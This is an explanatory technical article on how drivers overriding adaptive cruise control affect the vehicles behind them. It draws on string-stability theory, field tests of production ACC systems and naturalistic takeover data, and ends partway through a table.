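# How human overrides in one automated vehicle affect the traffic behind it

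## What is an override, and when does its disturbance grow behind the car?

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver-assistance system that holds a speed the driver has chosen and, when a slower vehicle appears ahead, keeps a set distance from it. The car measures the distance with its own radar or lidar and controls the throttle and brakes. Drivers choose the distance as a time gap, which is the time the car needs, at its current speed, to reach the point where the rear of the vehicle ahead is now. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a time gap of 1.1 s is 33 m. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds data that other vehicles send by radio, usually their acceleration, so a car can start to brake before its own sensors register much change and can therefore follow more closely. In a test project for Caltrans, California's transport department, the cars ran at gaps of 0.6 to 1.1 s under CACC and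 1.1 to 2.2 s under ACC.

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another under automated, usually connected, control. Some engineers use the word only for lines that keep a fixed distance in metres between vehicles at every speed, but in wider use it also covers lines that keep a fixed time gap. Milanés and Shladover (2014), in *Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data*, call keeping a fixed distance a much harder control problem than keeping a fixed time gap, which is closer to how people drive.

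The driver can override the automation at any moment, for example by braking because a lorry is drifting over the line, pressing the accelerator because the car is going too slowly, or switching the system off before an exit. The car's speed and following distance then change, often abruptly, and each vehicle behind has to respond in turn. In mixed traffic, some of those vehicles are driven by people and others by automated controllers. The disturbance may fade within a few cars or grow as it moves upstream, towards the vehicles behind. Much of the mathematics used to study this comes from research on human drivers, who can produce stop-and-go waves without any automation.

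### Who has to take over, and when

The standards body SAE International grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. ACC on its own is level 1, because it controls speed and distance while the driver steers. A level 2 system also steers, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in whenever the system handles a situation badly, even without a warning. At level 3, the system does all the driving within stated conditions, and the driver may attend to something else but must take over on request. Levels 4 and 5 do not need a driver who is ready to take over.

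In an override, the driver chooses to take control by braking, accelerating, steering or switching the system off. A takeover request is a signal from the automation that the driver must resume control. The system may also stop assisting because a sensor has failed or road conditions are beyond what it can handle. "Disengagement" covers every case in which automated control ends, whatever the cause.

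For the car behind, an override differs from a requested takeover mostly in timing. A takeover request can give the driver a few seconds to prepare, and the car may hold its speed in the meantime. An override often starts when the driver presses a pedal, so the car changes speed just as the driver takes control.

### What the rules say about the driver's power to override

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) is the main international text on level 2 cars. It comes from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries outside Europe also apply. The regulation covers systems that assist with both steering and speed, so it doesn't cover a car with ACC alone. It took effect in September 2024, and by May 2026 there were two series of amendments alongside the original text, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

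Under the original text, the driver must have a safe means to override or deactivate the system at any time. An override can involve the brake, accelerator, steering wheel or transmission, and the force needed to override the steering may not exceed 50 newtons. If the driver brakes harder than the system is braking, assistance with speed and distance ends and may not resume until the driver takes a separate action to restore it, so the line can contain a manually driven car for as long as the driver likes. If the driver accelerates harder than the system, the driver's input takes priority for as long as it lasts, and then the system resumes with the car's position changed.

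The same regulation governs takeover requests. If a driver looks away from the road, the system must give a prompt within 5 s and a stronger one within another 3 s. At most 5 s later, it must issue a "direct control alert", which tells the driver to resume unassisted control immediately. When the system detects that it has reached the edge of its operating conditions, it must switch to stand-by and notify the driver at once. After a failure, it must withdraw its assistance gradually if that is safe. UNECE uses "driver disengagement" to mean that the driver is inattentive, not that the driver has taken control.

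At level 3, UNECE's Regulation No 157 on automated lane keeping gives the activated system primary control of the car, but the driver can override it at any time. When the driver needs to take back control, the system issues a "transition demand", and it can stop the car if the driver doesn't respond.

Rules for fully automated driving are newer. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global set in June 2026. They are not yet in force as a UN regulation. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the underlying agreement six months to object, and the draft will be adopted unless more than one-fifth object.

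### What an override does to the cars behind

An override sends a change of speed down the line, and it also puts a human driver where a controller was.

This example uses invented but plausible numbers to show how an override can change the car's speed. The controller keeps a time gap of 1.0 s plus a standstill distance of 5 m (the space the car would leave if it and the vehicle ahead were stopped), which gives a gap of 35 m at 30 m/s. The driver takes over and prefers 1.5 s and 7 m, or 52 m at the same speed. To open the extra 17 m over 10 s, the car has to average 1.7 m/s slower than the vehicle ahead.

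How hard the car brakes depends on how quickly the driver widens the gap. If the driver adds 17 m over 10 s, slowing steadily for the first half and recovering steadily for the second, the car's lowest speed is 3.4 m/s below the leader's. It decelerates at about 0.7 m/s², which most passengers would hardly notice. Adding the same 17 m in 5 s requires a drop of 6.8 m/s and a deceleration of 2.7 m/s², which is firm braking, and the follower sees the brake lights.

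The human driver may stay in control long after the dip has passed, and so respond to the next disturbance, whatever its cause, in place of the controller. Whether this is bad for traffic depends on the controller. Some controllers damp disturbances that a person would amplify, but others amplify them more than a person does, so overriding them can help. Telling these controllers apart requires measuring how much each car amplifies or damps a disturbance.

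### String stability

A string of vehicles is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from each vehicle to the one behind. Li and Orosz (2016), in *Dynamics of Heterogeneous Connected Vehicle Systems*, use the term "plant stability" for a single car's ability to settle to a steady speed when the vehicles ahead don't disturb it. String stability is the car's ability to attenuate disturbances from those vehicles, and it is usually the stricter requirement. A car can follow its leader well and feel fine to its owner while making every slowdown slightly worse for the car behind.

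A simple following law shows how this happens. Let v be the follower's speed, u the leader's speed, g the gap between them, d the standstill distance and T the time gap. The follower's acceleration is

a = k1 (g − d − T v) + k2 (u − v)

The number k1 sets how strongly the car reacts to each metre of error in the gap, and k2 how strongly it reacts to each metre per second of speed difference. Now differentiate once with respect to time. The constant d drops out, and the gap changes at the rate u − v, so

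v″ = k1 (u − v − T v′) + k2 (u′ − v′)

The Laplace transform turns each differentiation into a multiplication by a variable s. Collecting terms gives the ratio of the follower's speed change to the leader's, which engineers call the transfer function:

V/U = (k2 s + k1) / (s² + (k1 T + k2) s + k1)

Suppose the leader's speed swings gently up and down with angular frequency ω. Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, and taking the magnitude of the ratio gives the gain, meaning the size of the follower's swing divided by the size of the leader's. The follower's swing is no larger than the leader's when

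k1² + k2² ω² ≤ (k1 − ω²)² + (k1 T + k2)² ω²

After cancelling k1² and k2² ω² from both sides and dividing by ω², what remains is

ω² ≥ 2 k1 − k1² T² − 2 k1 k2 T

String stability requires this at every frequency, including very slow swings where ω² is almost zero. The right-hand side must therefore be zero or less. Dividing by k1 gives the test:

k1 T² + 2 k2 T ≥ 2

*Traffic Flow on a Ring with a Single Autonomous Vehicle* (Giammarino, Baldi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same transfer function and an equivalent condition in different symbols, and derives them from a model of human driving. The same test therefore applies to human drivers and controllers, as long as this kind of law describes both.

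The condition depends on the square of the time gap, so a longer gap makes it much easier to meet. A stronger reaction to speed differences also helps. When a car doesn't meet the condition, all oscillations below a certain frequency grow, while faster ones still shrink.

At s = 0 the transfer function is exactly one for any k1, k2 and T, so every follower loses the same 17 m as the overriding car. Each ends up that far behind where it would have been, a delay of a little under 0.6 s at 30 m/s, unless some car in the line had room to spare. Tuning cannot change this distance, but it does affect how each car loses it. In a string-stable line, the dip in speed tends to spread out and become shallower as it travels back. Otherwise it can deepen from car to car, and a follower that has slowed too much must then go faster than its leader to catch up.

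### A worked example with fitted gains

Milanés and Shladover give realistic values for k1 and k2. They drove four Infiniti M56 saloons in a line on public roads, each with the maker's own ACC at a time gap of 1.1 s. The lead car alternated between 25.5 and 29.5 m/s, gently at first and then more sharply. The production controller has several blocks of logic that are hard to reproduce in a simulation, so they fitted the simple law to the recorded speeds and got k1 = 0.23 s⁻² and k2 = 0.07 s⁻¹. Their version of the law omits the standstill distance d, which does not affect the speed response. The model's typical error was about 0.3 m/s for the second car in the line and 0.8 m/s for the fourth.

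With these values, k1 T² is 0.28 and 2 k2 T is 0.15, so their sum is 0.43, far short of 2. Every oscillation with a period longer than about 10.5 s grows. Growth is greatest near 15 s, where each car multiplies the swing by 1.59. At that period, if nothing else intervenes, a leader who varies speed by 1 m/s produces a variation of 10 m/s in the fifth follower. The ten-second dip in the earlier example is slow enough that most of its energy lies at periods that grow.

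The table applies the same calculation to some variations. All the gains in it are derived from the model; none is a road measurement.

| Follower | k1 T² + 2 k2 T (needs 2) | Peak gain per car | Period at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = 0.23, k2 = 0.07, T = 1.1 s | 0.43 | 1.59 | 15 s |
| Same gains, T = 2.2 s | 1.42 | 1.04 | 24 s |
| k1 = 0.23, k2 = 1.0, T = 1.1 s | 2.48 | no growth | none |
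| k2 = 1.0 again, with a 0.5 s delay | 2.48 | 1.04 | 4.5 s |
| Human driver, from the ring-road model | 0.65 | 1.35 | 10 s |

Doubling the time gap removes most of the growth. With these gains, removing it entirely would take a gap of about 2.7 s, longer than any setting on the Caltrans test cars. The fit holds for the 1.1 s setting, and the real controller may well behave differently at 2.2 s. In the model, raising k2 to 1.0 also stops the growth, as would any value above about 0.78. But Milanés and Shladover caution that changing the gains to favour string stability may worsen other aspects of following that drivers care about. The maker had tuned this system for smoothness behind a single leader, and had given string stability more attention than many competitors had.

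The last row of the table uses the values Giammarino and colleagues take for human drivers, which other researchers had proposed from field data. Its peak gain is lower than that of the fitted ACC. The comparison is rough, because the human values are for slow, dense traffic on a ring and the ACC values are for a motorway. Still, it shows why nobody can assume that an override makes the line less stable, since a driver who takes over from an ACC like this one may amplify disturbances less than the ACC did. Milanés and Shladover found that their CACC cars responded like a simple lag, whose gain never exceeds one, so a driver who takes over from such a system and amplifies disturbances at all raises the link's peak gain.

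This calculation has become a standard way to judge a production system. Measuring directly how the gap disturbance grows requires at least three vehicles in a line. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) describes the alternative, which is to calibrate a model of the ACC's behaviour and then analyse the model. *ACC*, a documentation page for the widely used traffic simulator SUMO, describes a following model that builds on the 2014 work and adds separate modes for closing a gap and avoiding a collision.

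### What the linear test leaves out

The factor of ten is a worst case rather than a forecast, because it assumes that the leader oscillates steadily at the worst possible period. A single dip in speed is a mixture of periods, and most of them grow by a factor of less than 1.59 per car. Milanés and Shladover simulated five ACC cars with the same two gains. When the leader slowed from 30 to 26 m/s, the last car fell to 20 m/s. The drop grew from 4 to 10 m/s over four followers, or by a factor of about 1.26 per car. Growth of 1.59 per car would have produced a drop of more than 25 m/s.

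Delay is the most serious omission. Sensors take time to process data, and brakes take time to respond. Milanés and Shladover attribute the gap between theory and their cars' behavior on the road to such lags. Their fitted law has no delay term, so the two gains probably absorb some of the lag, which may partly explain why k2 came out so low. The fourth row of the table shows that a car can pass the test and still amplify swings because of delay. With k2 = 1.0 the sum is 2.48, which passes comfortably, yet if the car acts on everything half a second late, swings with a period of about 4.5 s grow by 4% per car. The simple condition misses this growth because it is derived from slow swings, while delay does the most harm to quicker ones. Li and Orosz put human reaction time at 0.4 to 1.0 s, which is similar to or longer than the delay in this example.

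Under automatic control, the test cars could not accelerate at more than 1 m/s² or decelerate at more than 2.8 m/s². If the controller, rather than the driver, suddenly had to widen the gap by the 17 m in the earlier example, the linear law with k1 = 0.23 would require a deceleration of 3.9 m/s², more than the car could deliver. Once a car reaches its braking limit, the gain no longer describes its response, and the gap shrinks further than the formula predicts.

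The assumption also fails for large disturbances. The transfer function describes small departures from a steady speed, and it allows a car's speed to drop by more than that steady speed, whereas a real car stops at zero. Milanés and Shladover expected that even their gentle speed profile would bring the tenth car in a line of ACC vehicles to a full stop.

The test also treats all vehicles as alike. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leveraging vehicle connectivity and autonomy to stabilize flow in mixed traffic conditions* that engineers can judge a whole string from one pair of cars only if every pair behaves the same way, which is untrue of mixed traffic and of human drivers in general. They designed a controller for a connected automated car that steadies the human drivers behind it, and calculated how many drivers it could stabilise. The number fell once they allowed for reaction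 times and differences between drivers. Earlier researchers concluded that automated cars could steady traffic if they made up 6% of it, but they assumed that drivers were identical and reacted instantly.

The most important omission for overrides is a change of driver partway through. A transfer function assumes one control law with fixed gains throughout. An override changes the law at a particular moment, which creates a difference between the current gap and the preferred one that must then be corrected. The test can be applied to the line of cars before the override and again after it, but neither result describes the transition, which produces the 17 m. Following drivers may also switch off their ACC. The prediction that the tenth car will come to a full stop assumes that every driver leaves ACC on, and Milanés and Shladover themselves doubted that anyone in the fourth car would.

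### Mixed strings: the head-to-tail test

Human drivers generally amplify disturbances, so almost any mixed string would fail a rule that every car must have a gain of one or less. Head-to-tail string stability requires only that the last vehicle's swing be no larger than the first vehicle's, whatever happens in between. In a line where each car responds only to the one directly ahead, the gains multiply, so their product must be at most one at every frequency. Li and Orosz use the head-to-tail criterion for lines that combine human drivers with connected cars. Some of these cars receive data from several vehicles ahead, in which case the simple product no longer applies.

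With the gains from the worked example, and ignoring delay, a follower with k2 = 0.07 amplifies swings in speed and followers with k2 = 1.0 attenuate them. It takes six of the attenuating cars to cancel the effect of one amplifying car, because five still leave a gain of 1.02 for swings with a period of about 18 s. If one of the six drivers overrides and amplifies such swings even slightly, the whole string starts to amplify them. An override by the driver of the amplifying car would instead reduce the string's gain if the driver's own gain were lower than the automation's.

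Milanés and Shladover simulated a line like this, with a leader followed by two ACC cars and then seven CACC cars. The ACC cars amplified the leader's speed changes, and the CACC cars behind them reduced the swings considerably. The example also shows that the criterion can miss a rough ride in the middle of the line, such as the third car's. The product is the same whatever order the cars are in, and it describes only the disturbance that reaches the tail. For safety, and for whether other drivers take over, the worst car in the string may matter more than the last one.

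### Ring roads and weak ring stability

Many experiments on traffic waves use a circular track because it simulates an endless road with a limited number of cars. In one of the best known, 22 people drove around a single-lane ring, and stop-and-go waves appeared without any obstacle. A later experiment put one automated car on the same kind of ring, and the waves died down.

A disturbance travels upstream through traffic, and on a ring road, unlike an open one, it returns to the car that caused it. If the product of all the cars' gains is large enough, the traffic can become unstable, with the oscillation growing over time, even though each car is stable on its own. The usual definition of string stability on a ring rules this out by requiring that all vehicles be identical and that none has a gain above one. Giammarino and colleagues object that no mixed traffic could satisfy this definition,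 since models of human driving all have peak gains above one.

Giammarino and colleagues propose weak ring stability in its place. For a given number of cars, each car's response to a disturbance must be finite at every frequency, and the peak response must not rise from the disturbed car to the car behind it, or from that car to the next. Individual gains may exceed one, and the cars may differ. They also check ordinary stability, and prove that a ring with one automated car is stable in this sense if that car's gain times the gains of all the human drivers does not exceed one at any frequency. This condition has the same form as the head-to-tail test on an open road.

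Giammarino and colleagues derived their results from the linear model and checked them in nonlinear simulations. A ring of three human drivers is stable and weakly ring stable, but a ring of 22 is unstable, which fits the waves in the experiment. When one of the 22 cars is automated, using a controller they modified from an earlier design, the ring becomes stable but not weakly ring stable. A one-second push on the automated car then produces a sizeable wave that passes through the other cars before it dies out, and random noise produces oscillations that keep appearing and fading. This qualitatively resembles the speeds recorded in the experiment with an automated car. When one car in four is automated, the ring meets both stability conditions. Whether a better controller could achieve this with fewer automated cars is an open question.

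These proportions do not carry over directly to an open road, because the ring is a harsher setting, where a disturbance comes round again. In the model, though, a single override can be enough to make the traffic unstable. This happens if the driver of the only automated car among the 22 takes over and drives like the rest, since traffic with 22 human drivers is unstable on the ring.

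## Do production cars on adaptive cruise control amplify disturbances?

The production cars in the main controlled tests amplified disturbances at their shortest following setting. At longer settings, the result depends on the road and the make of car. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) reviewed simulations, track tests and road trials in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, and concluded that the ACC in commercial cars is not string stable. Simulations had long suggested the opposite. In one from 2001, equipping 20% of vehicles with ACC removed almost all congestion.

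### From four cars to eight

The four-car test by Milanés and Shladover covered one model at one gap setting, so the amplification they found could have been specific to that model's controller.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2020), in *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two makers over more than 1,200 miles (1,900 km). Each car first followed a single leader, at its closest and furthest following settings. The leader held a series of steady speeds, alternated between two speeds, and made five-second dips in speed of 6 to 20 mph. The researchers then fitted the linear following law, with an added delay, to each car's data and found all seven string unstable at both settings.

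They checked this on a real line of cars. The leader was a modified Ford Escape hybrid that could follow a programmed speed precisely. Seven identical cars followed it on ACC at the closest setting, and a safety car stayed well back. The line settled at 50 mph (22.4 m/s), and the leader then braked quickly to 44 mph (19.7 m/s). Each follower braked harder than the one ahead, and the last fell below 25 mph (11.2 m/s). A drop of 6 mph had become a drop of 25 mph over seven followers, which is average growth of about 23% per car. (Korbmacher and colleagues give the final figure as 19 mph, but that is the amount the disturbance gained.)

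The last car's ACC then disengaged because the car had slowed below 25 mph, the minimum speed for ACC on that model. Its driver took over but did not override the system. The three models from the other maker could brake to a standstill under ACC, so drivers in a line of those cars would not have had to take over at 25 mph.

The fitted model underestimated the slowdown in this run. In simulation, the last car slowed only to just under 14 m/s, and its ACC would have stayed on. One possible reason is that the fitted delay was exactly 1 s, the maximum the fitting procedure allowed. Gunter and colleagues also simulated longer lines of all seven car models. The same 6 mph dip led to a collision or a disengagement by the 15th car in every case but one, although the simulated cars had no emergency braking.

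### Ten different cars, on the flat and on slopes

*Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest European test, held in October 2019 at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary. Ten cars, five of them fully electric, from seven makers followed a leader whose speed the researchers controlled. Some runs had fewer followers because any car with a fault had to drop out. The cars drove at traffic-jam speeds of 30 to 60 km/h.

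A robotised Smart led a line of cars on a nearly flat circular platform. It held 30 or 40 km/h, braked at 3 m/s² to a speed 5 to 30 km/h lower, and then accelerated back. Ciuffo and colleagues isolated 33 such events and compared the last car's drop in speed with the first follower's. The typical drop more than doubled from the first follower to the last car when every car used its shortest gap setting, stayed about the same at the medium setting, and shrank to nearly half at the longest. The order of the cars made no consistent difference.

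The second track had bends and slopes. The leader's cruise control was set to a constant speed, so the road caused every disturbance. In one run at 30 km/h with short gaps, the first car slowed to 26 km/h where a descent turned into a climb, and the last slowed to almost 10 km/h. On this track the typical disturbance grew at every gap setting, though least at the longest. Each car had to respond to the slope while reacting to the car ahead, which the linear test does not account for.

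The Toyota RAV4 appeared to damp disturbances in all conditions, while the Mercedes GLE and the Mazda 3 seemed to cause most of the growth at long gaps on the hilly track. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that the cars' positions in the line may explain these differences. If the Toyota result holds up, a production ACC can be string stable without radio links, and some of the paper's findings are more positive than its title.

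This test included overrides. The drivers were told to leave ACC on unless safety required otherwise, and in several cases a driver or the automatic emergency brake intervened to prevent a possible crash. Ciuffo and colleagues measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, rather than by these interventions, because a driver may intervene out of caution. At the shortest setting, time to collision fell towards the back of the line, and on the hilly track it was sometimes below 1.5 s for the last cars.

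### Why the cars amplify

A follower that brakes late has to brake harder because the gap shrinks as the leader slows. The follower must then drop below the leader's speed to reopen the gap, so the next car back faces a larger drop in speed.

Production ACC is slow to respond. Ciuffo and colleagues measured the delay between a change in relative speed and the resulting change in each car's acceleration, and took 1 to 1.5 s as representative. Korbmacher and colleagues cite an earlier test of five cars in Sweden that gave 1.7 to 2.5 s, and they attribute the delay to makers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, but part of it is mechanical. *A General Hierarchical Control System to Model ACC Systems* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed tests of six converted cars on a Chinese track. In its model, shortening the delay between the controller's command and the car's acceleration improved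 string stability more than tuning the gains did. A software update that changes only the gains may therefore achieve less than the simple formula suggests.

The cars also respond weakly to relative speed, which is the earliest sign that the leader is braking. In the fits by Gunter and colleagues, the gain on relative speed ranged from 0.10 to 0.29 s⁻¹. A car closing at 2.7 m/s (6 mph) would brake at only 0.3 to 0.8 m/s² in response to the speed difference, and most of the correction comes later, once the gap is too small.

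The fitted time gaps were short, from 0.7 to 2.2 s, which makes the stability test from the previous section harder to pass. Even a hypothetical car that combined the highest gains and the longest gap found among the seven models, with no delay, would score 1.6 on that test, which requires at least 2.

Longer gaps reduce amplification, but they take up more road. In the Hungarian test, only lines of cars at the shortest setting carried about 2,000 vehicles an hour, roughly what human drivers achieve, and they lost much of that advantage by amplifying slowdowns. After the leader slowed from 40 km/h to 20 km/h, flow was lower during the recovery than during the slowdown by 407 vehicles an hour at the short setting, 106 at the medium setting and 4 at the long one.

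### Could a stable car fit the data?

Most of these conclusions come from fitted models, and a small fitting error could in principle make a stable car appear unstable. Stern, Gunter and Work examined this possibility in *Modeling and assessing adaptive cruise control stability*, using a 2015 electric luxury saloon. They recorded how it followed a lead vehicle through nine speed profiles at its closest and furthest following settings. For each setting, they fitted the linear law twice, first without and then with the requirement that the model be string stable.

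Both models were unstable when fitted without a stability constraint. Requiring them to be stable raised the error in predicted speed by 26% at the closest setting and 7% at the furthest. The table gives each model's error on the fitting data and its score on the stability test, calculated here from the published parameters.

| Setting and fit | Time gap | Stability score (needs 2) | Speed error | Gap error |
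|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest, free | 0.5 s | 0.48 | 0.23 m/s | 1.5 m |
| Closest, forced stable | 1.5 s | 2.00 | 0.29 m/s | 3.6 m |
| Furthest, free | 1.7 s | 0.95 | 0.28 m/s | 3.0 m |
| Furthest, forced stable | 3.5 s | 2.00 | 0.30 m/s | 6.9 m |

On its own, a 7% loss of fit would be weak evidence that the car is unstable. The errors in the gap are stronger evidence, since they more than double at both settings. The forced models are also exactly on the boundary, and their gains on the gap error are close to zero. They do little more than copy the leader's speed, and at the closest setting they no longer reproduce the real car's overshoots.

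### Do newer systems still amplify?

The newest production cars in the tests above are 2019 models, and more recent papers have largely reused old recordings. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenACC, the public database that includes the Hungarian runs. It compares 269 electric followers with 57 combustion-engined ones, all on ACC, by matching cases in which the leader drove similarly. The electric cars followed more smoothly and more closely, with over 85% fewer critical safety events.

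That does not establish that electric cars damp disturbances along a line, because Geffen and colleagues split each line into pairs, and following one leader smoothly does not guarantee string stability. Ciuffo and colleagues expected electric cars to be more string stable because electric motors respond faster, but they saw no difference in their test.

Carmakers may have improved their controllers since 2019, and there is at least one way to do so without radio links. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* that a radar tracking two vehicles ahead is enough for string stability in a wide range of scenarios. But we won't know whether the systems on sale in 2026 still amplify disturbances until someone drives a line of cars using them behind a controlled leader.

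### Would a human driver do better?

Gunter and colleagues left the comparison with human drivers to later work, and cautioned that commercial ACC might still amplify less than people do. The Hungarian test allows a direct comparison, though of energy rather than speed. Ciuffo and colleagues calculated how much more energy the followers needed at the wheels than the leader, a difference that grows when cars keep slowing down and speeding up. The table shows the average for five followers on the hilly track.

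| Leader's speed | Human drivers | ACC, longest gap | ACC, shortest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13.6% | 9.6% | 28.9% |
| 50 km/h | 16.7% | 21.9% | 29.2% |
| 60 km/h | 10.8% | 2.4% | 24.0% |

Human drivers did better than short-gap ACC at every speed, but worse than long-gap ACC at two of the three speeds. The results varied a good deal between runs. The comparison may also overstate how well the human drivers did, because they could hear radio warnings of critical situations further ahead.

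In another set of runs, all the cars used the shortest gap except one or two in the middle, which used the longest. The cars behind them used 8 to 23% less energy than cars in the same positions did when every car used the shortest gap. Changing how one or two cars follow, as an override does, can therefore measurably affect the cars behind.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow*, came closer to testing the switch. On a straight track in China in October 2021, they spread six automated cars through lines of 7, 10, 13 and 20 vehicles, including the leader. The automated cars ran the researchers' own controller rather than a production ACC, with a time gap of 1.5 s and both gains set to 0.3. These settings give a stability score of 1.6, which means the cars mildly amplify disturbances. The leader held a constant 20 or 30 km/h, so any swings arose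 within the line. The researchers repeated the runs for the three longer lines with all six cars driven manually.

In the seven-vehicle line, where all six followers were automated, swings in speed grew only slightly towards the back. In the ten-vehicle line, they grew much faster when people drove those six cars, and the line's average speed fluctuated three to four times as much. In the lines of 13 and 20, who drove the six cars made little difference to the growth. The automation also lengthened the ten-vehicle line, which averaged 133 m at 20 km/h with the automation on and 102 m with it off. There were only a few runs at each setting, and in the human-driven runs people drove from the start, so no car switched from automated to human driving while moving.

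The drivers in that experiment clearly amplified disturbances, but *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026), by Zhou, Jin and colleagues, reports the opposite for a line of 25 human-driven cars in Hefei, China, behind a leader averaging about 39 km/h. Small fluctuations faded and no wave formed. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a line of ACC cars, using parameters published by Gunter and colleagues, six bands of slow traffic formed and moved upstream. They suggest that people leave disproportionately large gaps above a certain speed, and that the extra room absorbs small disturbances. The ACC systems they examined kept a nearly constant time gap.

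This comparison is between real drivers and a model because, as Zhou and colleagues note, there is no large set of recordings of ACC lines in everyday traffic. Rui Jiang and Junfang Tian co-wrote both this paper and the one on mixed lines, so the disagreement is not between separate research groups. Some of the disagreement may arise because Zheng and colleagues told their drivers to follow closely, as if in rush hour, and used a slower lead vehicle.

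On this evidence, a driver who takes over from ACC at its shortest gap will probably pass on less of the next disturbance than the ACC would have, as long as the driver does not brake hard when taking over. A driver who takes over at the longest gap on a flat road will probably pass on more, particularly if the driver closes up to the distance most people keep. At medium settings and on hilly roads, whether the driver passes on more or less than the ACC could depend on the make of car and the driver's habits.

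## How often do drivers override, and what does the car do in the next seconds?

When a driver takes over, the traffic behind has to react to what the car does in the next few seconds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents recordings of those seconds from ordinary trips, covering 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, mostly in North America. The recordings were made by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that people can add to their own cars. In about a third of the clips, openpilot was controlling the car. In the rest, it only recorded while the manufacturer's own system controlled the car.

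Wang and Zhou count a takeover whenever the log changes from engaged to disengaged, as long as the system had been on for a minimum time before the change and stayed off for a minimum time after. The count therefore includes cases when the system switched itself off and misses drivers who pressed the accelerator without disengaging the system. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the change to ten seconds after. It contains the driver's pedal and steering inputs, the distance and speed of the vehicle in front, and video of the road ahead.

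In 60% of the clips, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for a light or sign. Reviewers watched the videos and excluded these clips, leaving 6,206 takeovers in which the car stayed in its lane or kept following the vehicle ahead. These are the most useful for studying the traffic behind, because the overriding car stays in front of its follower. The sorting involved some judgement, and when the team relabelled 325 clips blind, the labels agreed 79% of the time.

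### Rates depend on what counts as a takeover

The clips can't be used to calculate the number of takeovers per mile because they leave out the driving between takeovers. Other sources give rates, but they count different things.

One estimate is that drivers take over voluntarily about once every four miles. It appears in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which uses a driving simulator to model overrides as the result of growing distrust. The paper credits the figure to a 2018 source listed only as "Toyota nds/cds", which probably stands for naturalistic and controlled driving studies. Toyota describes a project with both parts, one on everyday commuting and the other at the University of Iowa. The estimate is only a rough guide because it comes without a definition of a takeover or a count of miles.

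A field study of Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free level 2 system, gives clearer figures for how much drivers used the system. Drivers engaged it 422,000 times over ten months and drove 2.8 million miles with it on, according to slides on the website of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. That is about 6.6 miles per engagement. Some engagements ended because the system disengaged on its own, so overrides that switched it off must have averaged fewer than one every 6.6 miles.

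Several papers draw on a long-running Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study that records people driving cars with level 2 systems. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) covers 739 takeovers by 16 men from the study, half of whom drove Cadillacs with Super Cruise and half Teslas with Autopilot. It counts a takeover only if at least ten seconds of automation came before it and ten seconds of manual driving after it. Gershon and colleagues' 2021 paper on Super Cruise, also from the MIT study, counts more broadly. It found an average of 9.98 interventions or "transactions" per drive, according to American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021). Gershon had expected drivers to switch the system on when it was available and off when they left the highway.

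The highest override rate comes from Germany. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent cars to Porsche employees for a week of commuting and asked them to record a spoken reason for every intervention. Their final data cover 17 people. The system controlled only speed, but unlike ordinary ACC, it also used maps to slow down for speed limits, bends and roundabouts.

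| Source | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, citing Toyota | Voluntary takeover, undefined | One per 4 miles |
| NHTSA slides, Super Cruise | End of an engagement, for any reason | One per 6.6 miles with the system on |
| Yang and colleagues, Super Cruise | Driver takeover lasting at least 10 s | One per 56 minutes of all driving |
| Yang and colleagues, Autopilot | Driver takeover lasting at least 10 s | One per 55 minutes of all driving |
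| Gershon and colleagues, Super Cruise | Interventions or "transactions" | 9.98 per drive |
| Schwager and colleagues, Porsche system | Any intervention, including a change of set speed | One per 0.8 miles of commuting |

About a fifth of the German interventions were changes to the set speed on straight roads, usually to go slightly faster than the limit. Without those, drivers still intervened about once a mile. But only 14% of the distance was on motorways, and most interventions had nothing to do with a vehicle ahead. Drivers intervened 252 times, or once every 17 km (11 miles), because ACC had made an error in selecting the vehicle to follow or because they disliked how it was following. This rate is probably the best guide here to how often drivers correct ACC's car-following, though it leaves out changes to the time-gap setting, which Schwager and colleagues did not analyse.

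Drivers end automation far more often than the system does. Schwager and colleagues cite two MIT papers for this, Gershon's and *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020).

### The first ten seconds

Automation ends at almost the same moment the driver first acts. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began while the system was still on, but the median lead was only 0.08 s. A driver can also cancel with a button or stalk without touching the pedals or wheel, and the car then coasts until the driver presses a pedal.

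Which control drivers use depends on the situation. Wang and Zhou examined 308 disengagements that came soon after the car began closing on a vehicle ahead. In 209 of them the driver braked first, in 18 the driver steered without using a pedal, and in 15 the driver pressed the accelerator. Another 12 had no recorded input, so the driver may have pressed a cancel button or the system may have disengaged itself. In the remaining 54, the only input came more than two seconds before the disengagement.

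Yang and colleagues grouped takeovers by what the car did over the following ten seconds, whichever control the driver had used.

| What the car did | Super Cruise | Autopilot | Mean speed at takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
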